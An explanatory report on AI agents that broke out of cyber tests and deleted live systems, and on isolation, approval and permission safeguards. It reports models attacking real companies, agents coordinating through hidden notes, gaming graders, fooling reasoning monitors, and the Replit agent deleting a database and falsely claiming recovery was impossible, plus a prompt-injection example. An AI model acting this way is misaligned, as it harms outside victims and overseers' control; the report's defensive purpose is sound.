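All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by a testing company called Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

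| Model | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and entered a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within about an hour, after 15 outside systems had installed it |
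| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task | Anthropic found the incident about seven months later |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. The damage could have been worse if an ordinary programmer had installed the package, because they would have had less protection. The models mostly got into the companies through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had noticed the intrusion.

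Anthropic paused its cyber tests while it made the changes described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new monitoring program blocks a model's attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to commit to a set of rules. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff.

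### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents reached the internet by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, not through a connection left open by mistake, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

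Staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in the shared service, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems that month, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know how significant the problems were. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it, restarted the tests on 7 July, and lost control of the agents again the next day.

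The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between 11 and 13 July to try to cheat on their tasks, because they expected the site to hold the answers. Most already had the correct flag but wrongly thought the grading program would also check how they had found it, so the rest of the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI received an internal alert on 19 July, but did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July. It went public the following day. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They had also misused accounts and software belonging to customers of two other companies,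 and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. OpenAI had disclosed a separate problem a day earlier, when it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

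OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, shut down the research model and restricted access to the model's weights. It also paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools. It estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

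### Meta, Google and a British test

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner gave the model internet access. According to Reuters, Meta said the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, much as other companies' models had. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called it the third such disclosure in recent weeks. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed this happened during testing.

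On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online.

### Misconfigured tests or reckless models

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models to behave as intended. Claude had been told that there was no internet access, so it arguably had reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now also blames the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and for recklessness, which means being willing to do harm to finish a task.

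The clearest evidence comes from Mythos 5, which wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results that the model had seen, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of the cases where it took an action and saw the result.

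Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. When it added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model tried to leave the test site about as often as before. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when it read a clear statement that the system was live on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

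These replays began partway through a run, so they may partly measure a model's tendency to continue what it has already started. The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model stopped by itself in the original run but kept going in most replays, so its stopping may have been luck.

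Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test sites had been isolated as intended. This is consistent with its criticism of the models, because each incident needed both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. In the British case, the internet access was deliberate, so a configuration mistake cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is even harder to excuse, because some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then continued.

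The difficulty of the tasks probably contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear in the notes as a solved one. An agent that cannot succeed honestly, and has no accepted way to give up, has more reason to look for a way to cheat.

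Better training helps, but isolation remains just as important. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how to interpret the 30%, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

### What a safe test site needs

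A test site should have no route to outside networks by default. The rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* allow one connection, to the interface through which the model runs, and require testers to check the configuration before every evaluation. The check has to cover indirect routes too, because OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access but could use a service that did. Anthropic wants testers to have the model look for gaps in the site beforehand, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

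Testers should give each run its own short-lived credentials, then cancel them and erase the environment when the run ends, so that a stolen credential soon becomes useless. OpenAI had given many separate workloads the same credential for the shared service, which made it easier for agents to find one another's notes. It has stopped doing so. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Anthropic requires testers to keep the keys for the model's interface outside the environment.

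Someone outside the test also needs to be able to stop it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have helped on 27 June, but it may be too slow in other cases, since 15 systems installed the Mythos 5 package in about an hour. An automatic block is faster, provided the model's arguments cannot override it. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A firewall that refuses outside connections does not have this problem. The model should also have a way to stop, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently lacked.

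Testers need complete logs that the model cannot change. Anthropic could investigate an incident from January only because it had kept the transcripts. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their outputs to fool the grading program, although OpenAI found no case where this affected the records its monitors used. Logs are also of limited use if nobody reads them in time. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after its tests, so the first three incidents, which began in April, went unnoticed until July.

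The last requirement is to tell the people affected, who may otherwise keep using stolen passwords. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, but was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it published its account. Testers could decide in advance who will contact a victim and what evidence to send. They should also inform the makers of any flawed software, as OpenAI did with the company behind its shared service.

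Clear instructions are an easy addition. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the second sentence becomes false and may mislead the model, but the first still applies. Testers must also state which targets are permitted and confirm that each task has a solution. They could also easily check that no real company shares the fictional target's name.

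### OpenAI's proposals for shared duties

On 21 October OpenAI published a plan for governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, companies that host and run models, organisations that offer models or AI applications to the public, and users. In the full blueprint, OpenAI argues that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. It also wants governments to get advanced AI to defenders before attackers have widespread access to similar tools, and to deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

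Under these proposals, the online lender would be responsible for its passwords and payment database, its software supplier for the chat assistant, the hosting company for the computers that run the model, and the developer for the model and its test sites. This division is sensible because each company can fix things the others can't. Anthropic's incidents also support giving ordinary companies a duty to secure their systems, since better passwords might have kept Claude out.

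However, sharing the duties widely also benefits OpenAI. Hugging Face had weaknesses, but it had not agreed to take part in a test, and OpenAI was the only company that could have stopped the agents at the start. The division of duties is less clear when two companies run a test together. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular built the site, and each could have checked the internet connection. A law would need to make one of them responsible for that check, or each might leave it to the other.

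### The cost of testing without safeguards

Switching off safeguards makes a test more informative but also makes any mistake in isolating the test more dangerous. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

Suppose a developer makes 10,000 test runs and isolation fails in one of every 1,000, exposing ten runs. If an unprotected model attacks an outside system in 30% of exposed runs, the developer can expect three incidents. Protections that cut this rate a hundredfold would reduce the expected number to 0.03, or one incident in about 33 such series of tests. Without the protections, the developer would need isolation that fails only once in 100,000 runs to be equally safe.

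Testers can leave some protections on during a test. A filter that refuses all hacking would defeat the purpose, but a monitor that acts only when the model tries to leave the test environment need not affect the result. It is harder to decide whether to tell the model to stay within the exercise, because testers sometimes want to know whether it will do so without being told. They can simulate every outside system, as the AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra, but a model that suspects a simulation may behave differently in real use. The most realistic tests therefore need the strictest isolation, and testers have to keep improving it because more capable models are better at finding a way out.

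## Agents that deleted working systems, and what human approval can prevent

An agent can also do serious damage in ordinary use, with access that its user gave it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The obvious remedy, requiring human approval, can fail because people who approve an agent's requests all day tend to stop reading them. In one test with more than 1,000 people, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

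### Replit's agent and the live database

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. He was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

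SaaStr reports that the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands on live business data. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. The agent also made up reports and user data, and falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. HackerNoon reports that Replit restored the database, and The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that reverses database changes.

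Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked about an error will write a plausible explanation, and this one had just given a false answer about recovery.

The agent's permissions explain more about the deletion. Replit gave each app a single database for both development and real customers, so the agent could write to live data while working on the code. SaaStr admits it never thought the development and customer databases would be the same. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible".

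Within days, Replit introduced separate databases for development and live use, initially as a trial, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's documentation, the project editor keeps using the development database after a customer publishes an app, so later development does not directly change live data. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan changes without touching the code.

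Lemkin had asked for a checkpoint, but only in words, and no software enforced it when the model failed to follow the instruction.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or having flaws that would let them, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 56 of these, the model did not follow an explicit instruction, either because it ignored the instruction or because the software had removed it while shortening a long conversation to make room. A better model might fix the first problem, but it would not restore the missing instructions.

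### Kiro and Amazon Q

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours (The Decoder summarises their account). The newspaper's own report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

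Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

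The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the access settings made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same thing. But an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a whole working environment, so an excessive permission may be more dangerous when an agent has it. Amazon's own remedies included a human check, in the form of mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

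An excessive permission also let an attacker alter Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant in ARI's example, in July 2025. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* describes how the attacker added a prompt for wiping data. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the software's build system had a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to put code into the public repository, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it.

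ARI's figure of 964,000 installations may be too high for the altered version, since TechRadar reports nearly one million for the extension as a whole. The harmful code never ran. AWS replaced the token and released a clean version, and the incident became widely known after the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media, according to BeyondMachines.

The table considers what each of four measures could have done.

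| | Replit | Kiro | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permission | Prevents it, if the agent cannot write to live data | Prevents it, if the engineer's role excludes deletion | Prevents it, if the token cannot change the code |
| Separate test copy | Prevents it | Probably prevents it, if engineers try the change there first | Might miss it, since the code did not run |
| Backup | Reversed the damage | Might have shortened the interruption | Would have helped customers if the code had run |
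| Human checkpoint | Prevents it, if Lemkin understands the command | Probably prevents it, with a second engineer | Prevents it, if a reviewer reads the new code |

Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletions in all three cases without anyone having to spot the danger. Human approval depends on the person understanding the request, and Lemkin, who was working without a developer, might not have understood what a database command would do.

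Backups reversed the damage at Replit, but they often don't exist. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 23% of owners lost everything affected and another 17% lost part of it. Public reports probably overstate these shares, since people are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they quickly recovered. A backup also has to be stored where the agent cannot delete it, and it cannot undo a leak, such as an exposed password.

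### Which actions to stop for approval

Cybersecurity agencies from five countries have published joint guidance on agentic AI, their term for systems built from agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States and with the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. The guidance is cautious. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Its main recommendations on human approval are:

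- The people who design or operate a system should decide when an agent needs approval. The agent should not decide this itself.
- An agent should need approval before any high-impact action, and wherever a mistake would be expensive. The examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.
- A request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.
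- For moderately risky actions, several agents may have to agree. For high-stakes actions, a person must approve as well.
- The organisation should make clear who is responsible for errors.

The first recommendation is sensible because an agent that misjudges an action will probably also misjudge whether it needs approval. The guidance leaves organisations to decide which actions are high-impact, based on their possible effect, likelihood and reversibility.

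Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions an agent submits for approval is harmful, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. Each review then has a one in 2,000 chance of preventing a loss. If a review takes 30 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each review costs 50 cents and is worth doing only when the loss would exceed about $1,000. For the online lender, review would not be worthwhile for every draft letter or database search, but it could be for a message to 5,000 customers.

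Actions are most likely to pass this test if nobody can undo them, if they cost a lot, or if they reach people outside the organisation. A cost limit should apply to the day's total as well as to each action. If the lender requires approval only for single refunds above $500, an agent could still make 1,000 wrong refunds of $20 each.

Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed human approval, an agent that took 200 actions a day would have to stop for fewer than two of them. But Claude judged each action separately, often without information about what the customer's system would do with it, and almost half of the actions were software engineering, where changes are usually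 easy to undo. An agent that sends letters and moves money would have to stop more often.

Engineers can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked useful to the agent, but the user could still reject them.

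This replaces many interruptions with one review at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents already work roughly this way, because users inspect only the final result. A final review is fine for files that the system can hold back, but it comes too late for an email or a payment that has already been sent.

### What the approver must see

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, which often doesn't show what the command will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a routine instruction to build a program could also run a hidden script that reads the user's passwords, but the approver would see only the name of the build tool.

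Sometimes a reviewer needs to see more than the full command to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor the totals from some invoices, but not the invoices themselves. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

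Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They assigned 20 of 80 volunteers to each version and had everyone judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
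| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Whether stating the combined effect helped is less certain, because the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Reviewers also did no better with the last version when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than anyone would see at work, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious.

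The better requests also take about twice as long to judge, 33 seconds each instead of 16. At 200 requests a day, that adds up to almost two hours instead of nearly one. The lender could spare the extra time for ten requests a day, but perhaps not for 200.

Reviewers would also benefit from knowing whether an action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that vendors show this in the approval request. The approval should cover only the exact action on the screen. If the agent changes the recipient or the file afterwards, the software should request approval again.

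### Who may approve

The joint guidance includes an example that shows why it matters who approves an agent's actions. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, although the employee's do not. If the same employee could also approve the request, requiring approval would not protect the logs. The approver needs the authority to take the action personally and enough knowledge to judge it.

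For the riskiest actions, the approver should also be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. The engineer in the Kiro case wanted the change to go through, and a colleague might have asked why it required deleting the environment. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock works on the same principle.

In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). A briefing note had listed such changes among the contributing factors. According to Fortune (2026), the reference to AI later disappeared from the note, and Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

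Senior engineers are more likely to recognise a dangerous change, but there are few of them. If agents let junior staff produce three times as many changes, each senior engineer has three times as many to read, and may start approving them without much thought.

### How often people say yes

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Hossain and colleagues draw on research into this bias, including a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. They also draw on studies of computer warnings, which found that people tend to accept a consent box that looks like ones they have seen before. Approval fatigue is the form of this problem caused by repetition. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar requests, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping the review when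 in a hurry.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users have written rules that let some commands run without asking, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything.

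A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. To find out whether reviewers are reading the requests, someone has to plant a dangerous one and check whether they reject it.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also promoting a product that replaces human approval. Still, even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often, they would approve most of them.

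If an agent at the lender makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, it makes about 50 harmful requests in a working year of 250 days. A reviewer who catches half of them would let through about 25. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through 43.

The reviewer also gets very little practice at refusing. A reviewer who refuses 1% of harmless requests makes two mistaken refusals a day, or 20 for every harmful request caught. After colleagues have complained about delays for a few weeks, the reviewer may well start approving doubtful requests too.

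### Whether fewer checkpoints work better

The usual proposal for reducing approval fatigue is to ask people less often, and only about what matters. Some of the evidence supports this. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so they push back when they have something substantial to judge. But they may be rejecting plans because they want a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

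Anthropic's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often is not enough. Its testers did worst after 50 requests, but they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they were unlikely to be tired. If the lender's reviewer missed commands at that early rate all day, one harmful action would get through about every six days, compared with a little over five days at the tired reviewer's rate.

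In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted ones. A second group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven unwanted ones, because a model handled the safest ones. This group blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote rules in advance, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". They received about 11 requests each on average and blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked.

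Fewer requests did not make people more careful in this study, even when the requests were well chosen. But people spent only about two minutes on their decisions, too little time to get very tired, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Yan also added people to the third group after the original random assignment, which makes that group's result somewhat less reliable.

Requiring approval for the wrong actions can be worse than requiring it too often. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents, assuming that each approval request in a session made a person more likely to approve the next. When the software requested approval only for amounts of money and new payees, 31% of attacks succeeded. Attacks using actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points.

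The next table applies the same reasoning to the lender's 200 daily requests. It uses a catch rate of 75%, which is roughly what Hossain and colleagues found with their best presentation, so it is probably too high for people who rarely see a harmful request.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all 200 and catches 13.6% | 13.6% | 6 days |
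| A person reviews all 200 and catches half | 50% | 10 days |
| A person reviews ten, which include 80% of the harmful ones, and catches 75% | 60% | 12 days |
| A person reviews ten, which include half of the harmful ones, and catches 75% | 37.5% | 8 days |

Well-chosen checkpoints make the lender slightly safer than having a fairly attentive person review everything, and they require only a twentieth as many requests. If the checkpoints miss half of the harmful actions, the lender is less safe than with that reviewer, but still safer than with one who hardly reads the requests. The share of harmful actions that the checkpoints cover therefore matters at least as much as the reviewer's attention.

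### Letting software review the rest

Agent makers have mostly responded by giving the routine decisions to software. One method is a sandbox, a closed area where the agent can work without asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The same cut would reduce the lender's 200 requests to 32. However, a sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and it can block legitimate work, which tempts people to turn it off.

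A second model can also review the agent's requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how this works for OpenAI's Codex. Of 10,000 actions in a typical sample of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so people had to judge only three requests, when they would otherwise have had to judge all 720.

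In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. If it did as well on the lender's requests, one harmful action would get through about every 45 days. But the commands in that test were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. It usually rated the missed actions as risky but wrongly counted them as approved by the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of similar invented cases, and that attackers could sometimes mislead it.

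A reviewing model can also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the proposed actions, not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, criticizes commercial agents for often leaving users to choose between constant interruptions and an automated reviewer they barely control.

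Experienced users seem to supervise agents more by watching and interrupting them than by approving each action. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. This kind of supervision works well if the damage builds up slowly. It would not have saved Lemkin's database, because an agent can delete a database in less time than it takes a person to read the command.

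That leaves a few actions that are still worth having a person approve. People did poorly in Anthropic's test, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system, but neither experiment tested those conditions. The lender can test whether review works under them by occasionally planting a fake request that looks dangerous but does nothing. If its reviewers caught 25 of 50 planted requests, their true catch rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that they are reading the requests.

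## Limiting an agent's permissions to its task

Limiting an agent's permissions stops it from taking actions outside them, even if a reviewer overlooks a dangerous request. But it is hard to work out in advance which permissions an agent will need. In a September 2026 test, software that predicted the permissions for each task removed most of the unnecessary access but left 23% of ordinary tasks without a permission they needed.

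### Why job roles fit agents badly

Companies usually give people permissions according to their role. Everyone in an online lender's finance department, for example, might be able to read invoices, edit supplier records and make payments. An accountant needs all of these permissions over a month, but rarely for a single task. Changing them for every task would take too much of an administrator's time, so the lender lets staff keep more access than each task requires and trusts them not to misuse it.

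Permissions often far exceed what a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed.

Assigning permissions by role works even less well for agents than for people, because whoever grants the permissions learns the task only when somebody types it, and the agent then chooses its own steps. An engineer can read a payroll program's code to find out which permissions it uses, but an agent has no such code. Christodorescu and colleagues write that a language model "represents all possible programs at once".

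In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) emphasises that agents have one advantage over employees because their tasks arrive as text. Software can read the task, grant a few permissions in well under a second and withdraw them when the task ends.

### Five levels of access

Suppose an employee tells the lender's finance agent to pay one €1,200 invoice from Halden Print, a regular supplier. The lender can narrow the agent's access at five levels. One is the arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the amount of a payment.

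| Level | With the finance role | For this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Everything the finance department uses | Read an invoice, look up a supplier, make a payment |
| Use at this step | Any tool at any time | Payment only after the invoice matches an order, and only once |
| Arguments | Any amount up to €50,000, to any account | €1,200, to Halden Print's account on file |
| Data returned | Full supplier records and bank balances | Whether the invoice matches and whether the payment succeeded |
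| Delegation | Any agent it calls gets the same access | A helper agent may read this one invoice |

Hiding tools from the agent is the easiest of these measures. If the invoice contained a hidden instruction to change Halden Print's bank details, the agent would have no tool for doing so. But it would still have the payment tool, which is dangerous enough by itself that the lender also needs the other levels.

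For a payment, the limit on arguments, such as the account number and amount, probably matters most. The permitted values must not come from the invoice, because a fraudster who altered the invoice could then set the limit too. The software can take the account number from the supplier list and the amount from the employee's request. If the employee writes only "pay the attached invoice", the software has to get the amount from another source, such as the original order, or ask the employee.

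Limiting the data a tool returns to an agent protects against leaks. The payment tool can accept a supplier number and look up the bank account itself, so the agent never receives the account number and cannot reveal it.

When an agent passes work to another agent, the second should receive the same permissions as the first, or fewer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as a "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the joint guidance from five countries, the agent that cleared the firewall logs for an employee outside the IT department was such a deputy.

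Surapani and colleagues therefore want software to check every tool call separately. A valid credential shows which agent is calling, but the check also has to establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task, on what target and with which arguments.

### A test of permissions predicted from the task

Noyan built a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a fixed limit for each department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against risky combinations. One rule stops an agent that can read the database from also sending requests to websites, except in the data department, whose work sometimes requires both.

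The test used 600 task descriptions that a language model wrote for a fictional company with six departments. Each had a label listing which of 15 permissions the task needed at minimum. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100. Each permission counts for one, two or three points of exposure depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

| Checks in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
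|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% reduction in exposure does not by itself show that the classifier works well, because a system that granted no permissions would remove 100%. Better evidence is that the average task kept about 4.9 points of exposure, and only about 0.5 of those came from permissions the task did not need. Few companies give every agent all 15 permissions, so department limits are a more realistic starting point, and the classifier removed 78% of the exposure that remained under those limits.

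Noyan ran no attacks, so the study doesn't show how many the system would block. Fewer permissions leave an attacker less to exploit, but an attacker who can change the task description may get the classifier to grant more. Christodorescu and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which a different system, Progent, reduced the share of successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. Progent applies written rules to each tool call.

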